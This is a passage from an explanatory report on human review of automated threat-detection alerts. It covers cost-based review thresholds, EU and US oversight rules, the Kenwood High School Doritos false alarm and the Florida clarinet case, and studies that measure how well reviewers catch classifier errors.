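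| Cost of a false alarm (F) | Review band, perfect reviewer | Review band, fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.005% to 99% | 0.12% to 3.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.005% to 99.9% | 1.1% to 28.5% |
| 50,000 | 0.005% to 99.99% | 10% to 80% |

As false alarms become more harmful, the software needs far more certainty before it acts alone. The lower threshold, above which alerts go to a reviewer, rises too, because the reviewer may wrongly approve action on a harmless case.

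For some reviewers the band disappears altogether. Review pays at some score only if

r < (1 − a − m) × F × M / (F + M).

Review is not worth paying for at any price if the share of false alerts a reviewer approves (a) and the share of real threats the reviewer rejects (m) add up to 1 or more. For example, a reviewer who approves every alert has a = 1 and m = 0, and draws a salary without changing any decisions. An organisation needs to measure a and m before it can set sensible thresholds.

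### What the formula assumes

The formula needs calibrated scores, meaning, for example, that about 10% of cases scored at 10% are real threats. Many scores aren't probabilities. A face-recognition score measures similarity, but the chance that two faces belong to the same person also depends on who is in the crowd and who is on the list. Somebody has to convert scores into probabilities using cases with known outcomes from the place where the software will run, and repeat this when the base rate changes.

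The proportion of cases that are threats is hard to measure near the lower threshold. To be 95% confident that no more than 0.005% of the cases at a given score are threats, reviewers would have to examine about 60,000 of them and find none. The lower threshold will therefore depend partly on judgement, and an organisation should say so when it records the number.

Only the relative sizes of the three costs matter, because multiplying all three by ten leaves the thresholds unchanged. Someone still has to decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, but they don't have to put a dollar value on a life. It also matters whose costs they count. A school district that counts only its own expenses will set F too low, because its budget includes the reviewer's wages but not the fear of a student held at gunpoint.

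The algebra also treats a and m as constants, but in practice they may get worse when reviewers hurry or rely on the same records as the software.

### When a person must decide anyway

Above the upper threshold, the cost formula supports acting without human review, but a right to human judgement may forbid it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts significant decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. One argument for such a right is that fixed rules can't take account of circumstances nobody foresaw. Also, because the formula uses averages, it can justify stopping many harmless people to catch one dangerous one, and a person who has been stopped may reasonably object that the average is no reason to suspect them in particular.

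In the first example, honouring the right by sending a 10% case to the fallible reviewer costs 645 more than automatic action, mostly because of missed threats whose victims are other people. An organisation can reduce that cost by training better reviewers, but it can't set the right aside just because the calculation favours automatic action.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that requiring human oversight protects anyone. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight required. A reviewer's presence may then make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame for its errors onto junior staff. Green proposes that agencies instead justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it. The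 criticism is strongest where lawmakers want a reviewer to catch errors. It is weaker against a right to have a person consider one's case, which could matter even if the person were no more accurate than the software. Neither purpose is met if the reviewer approves everything.

A ban on automatic action changes both the amount of work and its order, because every case above the lower threshold must wait for a person. Reviewers should check the highest scores first, since a real threat among them will continue until somebody opens the alert.

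### Smaller actions first

The formula covers a single action, but most organisations can choose between mild and severe responses, each with its own threshold. If pausing an account costs 50 when the user is harmless and prevents half the harm when the user is dangerous, pausing is better than doing nothing when the probability of danger is above about 0.1%. If sending armed police costs 50,000 when the user is harmless and prevents all the harm when the user is dangerous, it is better than doing nothing only above about 33%. Once the account is paused, the police can prevent only the remaining half of the harm, so their threshold rises to about 50%.

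An organisation can let software take a mild, reversible step on weak evidence while a person investigates, and reserve severe steps for strong evidence. At a school entrance, the mild step might be to hold a bag until a second member of staff has looked inside.

A higher score from the same software adds little evidence for taking an irreversible step. If a crisp packet looks like a gun from one camera angle, the software may give the alert a very high score and still be wrong. A view from another camera, or a report from an adult in the room, can expose the mistake because neither depends on that angle.

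Reversible steps can also do harm. If pausing a harmless account costs 50, pausing 10,000 of them costs 500,000, and a pause may warn a dangerous user that somebody is watching. Some steps are reversible only for a while. An airport can release a passenger after an hour's questioning, but the flight may have left.

### If nobody answers

Waiting for a reviewer also gives some threats time to succeed. If one real threat in ten succeeds during the wait, even a perfect reviewer leads to as many misses as one who causes no delay but wrongly cancels action on a tenth of real threats. The upper threshold in the first example then falls from 99% to 4.7%. Every review step therefore needs a deadline and a decision, made in advance, about what happens when it passes.

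If no one reviews an alert before the deadline, the system must either act on it or dismiss it. Acting has the lower expected cost when the probability of a real threat is above F / (F + M), where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed threat. If M is 100,000, that threshold is 0.5% when F is 500 and 33% when F is 50,000. The system might therefore lock a door automatically after a timeout, but it should rarely send armed officers. It is usually better to pass the alert to a second reviewer before the deadline, and to let a reversible hold continue if that person doesn't answer either.

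In a busy office, the default decides most cases. If the reviewer from the queueing example, whose checks average three minutes, is busy 95% of the time, about 80% of alerts will still be unopened after a ten-minute limit. That falls to 41% if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and to about 0.5% at 10%. A manager may therefore call a system "human-reviewed" when people review only a minority of its decisions.

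Under a rule of "act unless someone objects", an absent reviewer counts as having approved the action. The log should show that the action was triggered by a timeout, so that nobody later assumes a reviewer approved it. Where the law requires a person to decide, a timeout that triggers the action is unlawful, even if its threshold is sensible.

### Airline passengers in the EU

Under the EU's passenger name record (PNR) directive, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and with criteria set beforehand to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A staff member must then review each match individually before the unit can pass it to the police or another authority.

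In June 2022 the EU's highest court ruled on the directive in case C-817/19, brought by the human rights group Ligue des droits humains. The judges noted that in 2018 and 2019 human reviewers had rejected the matches for at least five out of six people the software identified. If the reviewers were right, the software's precision was at most about 17%. The figure doesn't measure how many real suspects the reviewers wrongly cleared or how many the software missed.

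The court accepted the system despite this error rate, but held that its suitability depends essentially on the human check working properly. Authorities may not take a decision that significantly harms a person based on automated processing alone, and where appropriate they must prefer the reviewer's result to the software's. The unit may not pass on a match unless the review leaves a reasonable suspicion, so it must hold any match that has no review result yet.

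The judges also required member states to give reviewers clear, objective criteria and enough resources, and required the units to document both the automated processing and the human check. The court ruled out machine learning that can change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Such software might make it impossible to find out why a passenger matched, which would leave the reviewer unable to check the reason.

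### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets broader duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14* (European Commission), providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system safely. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to check every alert.

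Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, has a stricter rule: nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person makes mistakes at the rates used above, and their mistakes are independent, the share of false alarms that gets through falls from 20% to 4%. The share of real matches rejected rises from 10% to 19%, because either person can block a match. For the 10,089 alerts in the million-case example, 400 harmless people would face action instead of 2,000, and 17 real threats would be dismissed instead of 9. The rule makes sense where wrongful action is a greater worry than missed threats. But EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate, and they are among the authorities most likely to use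 the technology.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the European Commission's *Article 12* page lists the minimum: when each use began and ended, which database the software searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The list omits the score, the threshold and the reviewers' reasons, so an organisation that keeps only the minimum could later find out who confirmed a mistaken match but not why. Users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Complaints and court cases can easily arrive later, so six months is a weak standard for anyone who plans to review old decisions.

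Article 26 lets police start searching recorded footage before they have authorisation. They must request it, in advance or within 48 hours, from a judge or an authority whose decisions are binding, except when they are making a first identification of a suspect from objective facts. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. The article sets a deadline for the request but none for the answer, so it leaves open how long a search may continue while police wait for a decision. Police may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the software's output.

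These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

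The AI Act's rules apply to a system already on the market on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Further units of the same unchanged model are also exempt, so a private company could install a 2027 model in 2031 without meeting Article 12 or 14. Older systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030. Until then, the GDPR and the court's ruling on passenger data provide more protection than the AI Act's oversight rules.

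### American agencies and weapons

U.S. federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, which Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* describes as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* lists seven minimum practices, including testing before use, ongoing monitoring, staff training, and human oversight and intervention. People harmed by a decision should get timely human review and a chance to appeal, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. Agencies must also have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that performs badly.

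The memorandum lets agencies decide how much oversight a system needs, and a person's review may come after the action. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must publish the waiver. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document their compliance. FedScoop found that some had met the requirements, others had reclassified their systems or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying a system can be legitimate, but it removes the duty to oversee it, so an outside reviewer should ask for the reasons.

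M-25-21 doesn't cover national security systems. For weapons, the Pentagon has Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it reissued in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, though it is often read that way. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Human-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from that review, provided they don't target people. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

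The directive requires weapons that can't finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended to break it off or get further input from the operator. Breaking off is usually safe when the target is a building, but not when a battery is under missile attack. In that case, the safeguards have to come earlier, in the criteria the software uses and the information it gives the crew.

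## Making an override take effect

Every calculation in the previous section holds only if the reviewer's decision takes effect. If a reviewer cancels an alert and armed police come anyway, the organisation has spent effort on the review and still suffers the harm of the false alarm. This happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County on October 20, 2025, although the reviewers had reached the right answer within about two minutes.

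### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

Taki Allen, 16, was eating Doritos outside the school with three friends after football practice when Omnilert's software flagged something in his hand as a possible gun. Omnilert's monitoring staff saw the image first and thought it closely resembled a gun, so they verified it and forwarded it within seconds, according to The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. Baltimore County Public Schools later published a timeline of what followed.

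| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | The district's safety director, a safety manager and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

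Police drew their guns, detained all four students and found no weapon. The reviewers had cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it, so a faster review would not have helped.

Under the district's procedure, the safety department decides whether to call the police, and other staff receive alerts and cancellations only "for awareness". But a principal who receives a picture of an apparent gun at the school and knows a police officer's phone number can start an armed response, even if the procedure doesn't give principals that role.

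### The Inspector General's findings

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and reported the following month. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, five people from the school system and ten from the county police had received the alert. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. The investigators concluded that someone using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand could miss the text announcing the cancellation. The principal told them that this had happened, and that the cancellation became apparent only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

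The investigators could not establish how well the district had prepared its staff. They heard that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but nobody gave the investigators attendance logs to confirm it. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training.

They also disputed the popular account of the mistake. They thought the software reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near hip or pocket level and held an item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Omnilert had blamed the lighting and the colours of the bag as well as the way he held it. If the investigators are right, teaching the software to recognise Doritos would not prevent similar false alarms, because a phone held the same way might also trigger one.

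Of the thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% required staff to notify the police. Some of the others may also have been correct. For example, the software may correctly spot a toy gun that a teacher can take away.

The Inspector General found no racial bias, reasoning that the software examines objects and does not consider race or gender. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part. The Inspector General's reasoning rules out race as an input, but only comparing false alarms across groups could show whether the software errs more often with some students than with others.

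The investigators recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train executive staff and police twice a year. The district agreed and said it had already retrained administrators and police. The investigators also warned that the district loses control of alert notifications once police are involved, as WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports.

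### The students' lawsuit

On November 17, 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual school and police officials. No court has ruled on their claims. According to the complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the software rated its confidence in the alert at 90%, and the district had set the system to notify administrators and police once Omnilert's staff approved an alert. An automated cancellation notice went to the original recipients. More than ten minutes later, the principal allegedly took a screenshot from the original alert and sent it to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. Officers were on their way at 7:21.

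Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, reports that the students also allege these officers had not seen the cancellation. WMAR-2 News reports their allegation that the officers had the picture but did not review it before drawing their guns. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, quotes the accusation that officials used the system with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That may be too strong, since the district described a procedure a week after the incident. The missing training logs fit a weaker claim, that some staff did not know the procedure.

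The students want damages and an order barring the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*.

Omnilert apologised to the students and said it would respond in court. In its statement to WMAR-2, the company said everyone who received the alert was also told of the cancellation and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The district and the police declined to comment to WMAR-2 on the suit. In TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026), a district official defends Omnilert as one part of a "multi-tiered approach" to safety.

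The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says the principal overrode the cancellation and questions whether the principal had the authority to do so. The principal reported to investigators not having noticed the cancellation. The remedy depends on who is right. A rule about who may reverse a cancellation would restrain a principal who knew about it and disagreed, but wouldn't help one who never saw it. Other districts can't know which failure they will face, so they need to prevent both.

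### Who may cancel and who may reverse

At Kenwood it was clear, at least on paper, who could cancel an alert, but not who could reverse a cancellation. The district's spokeswoman first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, then clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with central security staff. The district has since told administrators to take concerns to its executive director of school safety or executive director of schools.

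The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends a stricter rule in *Omnilert*, under which nobody should override a cancellation unless designated reviewers agree. This could be dangerous if it applied to every kind of evidence, because a principal who is looking at a gun should not need permission to call the police.

A workable rule can depend on whether the person has new evidence. A principal who disagrees with the reviewers about the same picture should call them and look at it again with them. A principal who sees a gun through the office window should call the police immediately and tell the reviewers afterwards. Calling the reviewers only works if someone answers, and the principal at Kenwood reported trying to contact safety staff after seven in the evening. Staff therefore need a number that reviewers answer whenever the software is running,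 and a second number in case they don't.

### A cancellation that people notice

Sending the cancellation to everyone who received the alert, through the same channel, is an obvious precaution, but it was not enough in this case. The students and Omnilert both say the system did this. The cancellation was a separate message, though, so someone could open the earlier one, watch the video and zoom in on the hand without learning that the alert was no longer active.

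Replacing the alert is safer than adding a message to it. The original link can open a page that always shows the current status, with the word "cancelled" and the time written across the picture itself so that zooming can't push them off the screen. Omnilert's notifications can already include an alert's status, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). Screenshots can't be updated, so every image should include an alert number, the time and a warning to check the status before acting.

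Sending alerts to fewer people also helps. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of overlooking a cancellation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n recipients overlooks it is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is about 6% for three recipients and 26% for fifteen. Most people who overlook a cancellation will do nothing, but with thousands of alerts, sooner or later one of them will call the police. A short list has its own risk, since the people closest to a real gun may hear about it later.

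### Holding back the police

The ten police recipients at Kenwood got the alert before the district's reviewers had finished reviewing it. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling* reports that the superintendent at the time described a different order, in which emergency responders get the information after someone verifies the threat. Her description matches what happened only if "someone" can mean Omnilert's monitoring staff.

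If the software had withheld the alert from everyone but the three reviewers until they validated it, the principal would have had no picture to forward. But holding alerts for review delays the response when the gun is real. According to the complaint, officers reached Kenwood two minutes after dispatch, so a two-minute hold could double a school's wait for them. A district can shorten the hold by paying reviewers to be ready at once, and it can let staff lock a door in the meantime. Legislators tend to focus on the delay. Maryland has commissioned a two-year study, described in MCSS (2025), of how schools can detect deadly weapons and report them rapidly to the police, but a system that reports faster also needs a faster way to withdraw a report.

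Even with a hold, some calls will reach the police after a cancellation, and the officers who respond may not be on the original list of recipients. The Lawyers' Committee recommends that cancellations enter the dispatch system automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. At Kenwood, the cancellation came about 15 minutes before the dispatch, when there was no police call to attach it to. The dispatch system would have had to store the cancellation under the school's name and show it when the call came in.

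Officers who hear a call about "a suspicious person with a weapon" could easily assume that an eyewitness reported it. If the dispatcher tells them that software flagged an object, that three reviewers cancelled the alert at 7:06 and that the principal is still worried, they have reason to start with a conversation. The dispatcher should also look at the picture, because an officer driving to the scene can't study it safely.

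### Rehearsal

Staff rarely practise on real threats. Engel says Baltimore County has 12 false alarms a day. If these were spread evenly over its 165 schools, each would have about 13 in a school year. Fewer than 1% of alerts require the police, so a typical principal would face such an alert less than once in seven years.

A drill can test the step that failed at Kenwood. The district issues a test alert in the evening, cancels it two minutes later, and has someone ask the principal about it ten minutes after that. The organisers then record who knew of the cancellation and whether the precinct could find it. They should warn dispatchers and officers beforehand so that nobody sends a real patrol. A drill also gives better evidence than an attendance sheet, because people who attend a meeting about alerts can still miss a text message.

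It takes many drills to show that a system is safe. If 60 recipients in a row notice the cancellation, the district can be 95% confident that the chance of a recipient overlooking it is below about 5%. But if each recipient has a 5% chance of overlooking a cancellation, the chance that at least one of 15 will do so is still 54%. This is a reason to change the message and shorten the list before relying on training.

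### The clarinet in Florida

In December 2025, ZeroEyes's software flagged a student's clarinet as a gun at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The company's analysts did not stop the alarm, so the school went into a "code red" lockdown and police responded. According to TechSpot, the principal then asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. This request suggests the school thought the student had held the clarinet like a gun.

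At Kenwood, human review led to the correct decision to cancel the alarm, but the cancellation did not take effect. In Florida, the alarm passed human review, so delivering cancellations better would not have prevented the lockdown.

TechSpot says human review apparently failed, while ZeroEyes defended the decision. They may be judging the analyst by different standards. If the analyst's job was to decide whether the object was a gun, the analyst made a mistake, but if it was to pass on anything that could be a gun, the analyst may have followed instructions. An organisation that buys such a service should get the analyst's instructions in writing, because they determine how many false alarms will reach the school.

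A lenient first check is reasonable if a second person can still stop the response. However, in the few seconds ZeroEyes takes to send an alert, an analyst has time to glance at a picture but not to phone the school and ask whether the student plays in the band. The alert goes to the police as well as the school (ZeroEyes press release, 2026), so a teacher who recognises the object as a clarinet can only try to call the response off.

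### Whether to err toward alarm

The argument for sounding the alarm in doubtful cases is that people can die within seconds if a gun is missed, whereas a lockdown over a clarinet mistaken for a gun ends with everyone unhurt. At Antioch High School, the gunman fired ten shots in 17 seconds. The software does sometimes find real weapons. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district whose system identified six firearms. Omnilert defends its software's sensitivity by arguing that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome.

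Opponents answer that an armed response is itself dangerous. According to the complaint, one officer at Kenwood thanked the students for not running away, which "would have been a real problem". Allen went into therapy and avoided the benches where police had seized him. Frequent false alarms may also teach staff to ignore the alerts. According to a 2024 paper on firearm detection cited by Undark, there is little or no empirical evidence that AI systems prevent shootings in real settings such as schools. The six firearms are evidence of detection, but not of how many shootings would have followed.

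Part of this dispute disappears once the two sides say which alarm they mean. Omnilert's argument is a good one for showing a doubtful image to a reviewer, which costs a few minutes of work. It takes much more to justify sending armed officers. Suppose 1% of alerts are real threats, and each reviewer approves 20% of false alarms and cancels 10% of real threats, as in the previous section. If one reviewer confirms an alert, the odds that it is real are

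(1 / 99) × (0.9 / 0.2) = 1 to 22.

Sending the police then has the lower expected cost if a missed threat is more than 22 times as bad as a false armed response. Now suppose that one reviewer cancels the alert, and a second person, equally reliable and judging independently, thinks it shows a gun. The odds become

(1 / 99) × (0.1 / 0.8) × (0.9 / 0.2) = 1 to 176.

Someone who considers a missed threat 100 times as bad should therefore send police to the confirmed alert but not to the cancelled one. The case for respecting the cancellation was probably even stronger at Kenwood, because three people had agreed on it. But they were looking at the same alert, so their agreement counts for less than three independent opinions would.

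The calculation does not determine how much worse it is to miss a gun than to have frightened officers point guns at children. Parents, police and school boards can reasonably disagree about that. A district should decide before an alert arrives, when it has time to consult the people either mistake would harm.

### When a person raises the alarm

An override can also raise an alarm. At Antioch, the gun stayed out of the software's view, so only a person could have raised one in time. Before the shooting, the student posted photos from a school restroom and reportedly began a livestream. A viewer who recognised the school could have warned it.

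The lack of a software alert is little reason to discount a student's report of a gun if the software had no chance to see the weapon. Suppose the software catches 90% of guns that appear on camera, but only one gun in five appears on camera. It then misses 82% of guns. If the student's report had a 30% chance of being true, the lack of an alert lowers that chance only to 26%. If the student reports the gun in a corridor where a working camera would certainly have seen it, the lack of an alert lowers the chance to about 4%. The reviewer therefore needs to know what the cameras cover before treating the lack of an alert as reassurance.

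It should be easier to raise an alarm than to cancel one, because a mistaken report takes up a few minutes of the reviewers' time, but a mistaken cancellation may leave a gunman unchallenged. Any student or teacher should be able to start a review, even if the software has not detected a threat, but only named people should be able to end it. Reports from people can also be mistaken or malicious, so a reviewer should check them before they go to the police, unless there is immediate danger. If a report turns out to be false, the cancellation has to reach everyone who heard the report.

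The reviewer also needs to know where a report came from. The principal's call at Kenwood reached the police as a report from a person, but it was based on the same picture the software had flagged. A dispatcher who received both the alert and the call might have mistaken them for two independent warnings. If the caller must say whether anyone has seen the weapon in person, the dispatcher can tell a new sighting from a forwarded alert.

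## Measuring whether reviewers catch the classifier's errors

The calculations so far have assumed that a reviewer approves 20% of false alarms and cancels 10% of real threats. In the million-case example, that reviewer would approve about 2,000 of the 9,999 false alarms and 81 of the 90 real threats. Precision would rise from 0.9% to 3.9%, so about 96 of every 100 approved alerts would still be harmless. The reviewer would also cancel nine real threats, raising the total missed from ten to 19. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on the reviewer's two error rates, which an organisation can't get from its ordinary records.

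### Why override rates mislead

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of alerts that reviewers cancel. Suppose it is 5%. If 95% of the alerts are real, the reviewers may be catching every error. If only 0.9% are real, they are approving about 95 of every 100 harmless cases. Let π be the precision before review, with a and m again the shares of false alarms approved and real threats cancelled. Then

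override rate = π × m + (1 − π) × (1 − a).

Even if π is known, this is one equation with two unknowns. In the million-case example, the override rate is 79.4%. A reviewer who cancelled the same share of alerts at random would cancel about 71 of the 90 real threats instead of nine.

When nearly all alerts are false, the override rate gives a fair estimate of the share of false alarms that reviewers catch, but it is almost useless for estimating the share of real threats they wrongly cancel. If the reviewer in the example cancelled every real threat instead of none, the rate would rise by less than one percentage point.

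Green cites European and British guidance under which a decision counts as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. Frequent agreement is a sensible reason to investigate, but a lower agreement rate is a bad target because a reviewer can reach it by cancelling alerts at random. Green adds that people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases, so more overrides can mean more errors.

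### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates two things that the override rate mixes together. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a reviewer tells real threats from harmless cases. Response bias, written c, measures how far the reviewer leans towards one answer. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left, so that z(0.5) is 0. Then

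d′ = z(1 − m) − z(a)

c = −[z(1 − m) + z(a)] / 2.

For the reviewer in the example, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.2) is −0.84, so d′ is 2.12 and c is −0.22. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer approves the same share of real threats as of false alarms. A reviewer leans towards approving alerts if c is negative and towards cancelling them if c is positive.

| Reviewer | False alarms approved | Real threats cancelled | d′ | c |
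|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 20% | 10% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Equally skilled, quicker to cancel | 5% | 32% | 2.12 | 0.58 |
| Cancels at random | 21% | 79% | 0 | 0.82 |

The reviewer who is quicker to cancel would raise precision to about 11%, but would also cancel 28 real threats. If managers dislike that tradeoff, they can change the instructions, for example by asking reviewers to forward anything that could be a gun. New instructions won't help a reviewer with a low d′, who needs clearer pictures, more information or better training.

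The formulas assume that the strength of evidence a reviewer perceives follows one bell curve for threats and another of equal width for harmless cases. They also fail if a reviewer never misses a threat or never raises a false alarm, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. Researchers therefore often pool many people's answers.

### Look-alike faces

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) used these measures in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* to test how well people catch the mistakes of face-recognition software. They took four commercial algorithms of comparable accuracy and found the thresholds at which each wrongly matched one in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 pairs of different people. The ranges between neighbouring thresholds gave three levels of security. For each algorithm, they chose the three highest-scoring false matches at each level and added three true matches.

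The 801 reviewers had no training in comparing faces. Each saw 12 pairs from one algorithm, in random order and with no time limit, and rated each pair on a seven-point scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person. Nobody told them what the algorithm had decided.

| Security level | Software's false-match rate | False matches caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 91.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
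| Medium | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 90% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Higher | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 79% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

In the paper's figures, reviewers' detection of false matches fell from 91.5% to 79% at the strictest level, so the share they missed more than doubled, from 8.5% to 21%. The paper's discussion wrongly describes this as detection falling by more than half.

The decline occurs because a stricter threshold removes the false matches with the lowest similarity scores, which people tend to find easiest to reject. Fewer errors remain, but they are pairs of people who resemble each other.

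This is no reason to loosen the threshold, because a stricter setting is much safer overall. In a million comparisons of different people, the loosest setting would produce 1,000 false matches, and at the rates in the table, reviewers would miss about 88 of them. A threshold of one in 100,000 would produce ten false matches, of which reviewers would miss about two. However, an organisation that adopts the stricter setting can't keep quoting the catch rate it measured before.

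The share of errors that reviewers missed also varied by algorithm. At the strictest level, the published d′ and c values imply that reviewers missed about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from a third and 29% from the fourth. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should consider both how often an algorithm makes errors and how well people can catch them. That is good advice, but this ranking is weak evidence for choosing a product because it rests on only three face pairs per algorithm. With about 200 reviewers for each algorithm, the figures are precise for those pairs, but it is uncertain whether they apply to others. A police force would learn more by testing its own reviewers on false matches from its own software.

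The reviewers accepted only 67% of the true matches. The experiment may partly explain their caution, since nine of the 12 pairs showed different people and the analysis counted "not sure" as a rejection. Still, such caution can do harm when the software is usually right. Only ten of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts were false. Officers who judged faces as these volunteers did would have caught about eight of the ten but rejected roughly 680 correct matches. Real officers can also ask the person's name, which is a better check than looking at the picture again.

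All the photographs were of passport quality, so reviewers would probably do worse with street cameras. Trained examiners would probably do better.

### When the reviewer knows the machine's answer

The volunteers didn't know the algorithm's decision, so the experiment left out automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias can lead a person to act on a wrong alert or overlook a danger because no alert came.

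Two studies from 2020 reached opposite conclusions about people who do see the machine's answer. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which reports to investigate. Software gave each report a score from 1 to 20. It flagged a report for investigation if the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was high enough, and a screener then needed a supervisor's approval to drop the report. For more than a year, a fault caused some scores to be calculated from wrong data.

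Screeners investigated 66% of the flagged reports, but only 57% of those that would not have been flagged if the data had been correct. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After visiting the families, the agency offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range, which supports the screeners' choices.

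The screeners didn't follow the software blindly, but they still accepted more than half of the mistaken flags. A flag counts as mistaken here if the software would have scored the case differently with correct data, so the child may still have been in danger.

In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) collected 1,640 short statements about plans for the coming week, some true and some invented, and trained software to tell them apart. The software was right 69% of the time. When people saw its result and could overrule it freely, accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as guessing, and the share of lies caught dropped from 76% to 25%. When people could move the software's score by at most ten points out of 100, accuracy was 67%.

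Kleinberg and Verschuere suggest truth bias, the tendency to believe what others say, as an explanation. If people applied that bias equally to every statement, it can't be the whole explanation, because it would change the criterion, c, but not the sensitivity, d′. By their figures, d′ fell from about 0.96 to 0.03, so people removed nearly all the useful information in the software's score. They also didn't help where the software was unsure. When it put the probability of a lie between 40% and 60%, it was right 62% of the time, while people who could overrule it were right 55% of the time. Sending doubtful cases to a person therefore helps only if that person can judge them more accurately than the software.

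The results were opposite most likely because the Allegheny screeners had information that was missing from the faulty scores. They had heard the call and could open the original records, and many had done the job before the software arrived. The people judging lies had only the text that the software had already analysed. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but it fits the Patriot shootdown, in which the crew's main check relied on evidence the software had already used.

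Green treated Allegheny as an exception in a mostly discouraging literature. In one study of live facial recognition in London, police judged the software's matches correct three times as often as they were. Other research found that explanations of an algorithm's output can increase people's trust in it even when it is wrong, and that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify.

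Later work on aircraft identification is a little more encouraging about training. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seven or ten seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice that was correct or incorrect at random and was described as coming from an AI or a human analyst. They could change their answer after seeing it. People with the least background in AI switched after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those who knew somewhat more and fell to 16% among those who knew most. These rates don't measure error, because switching is the right response to good advice.

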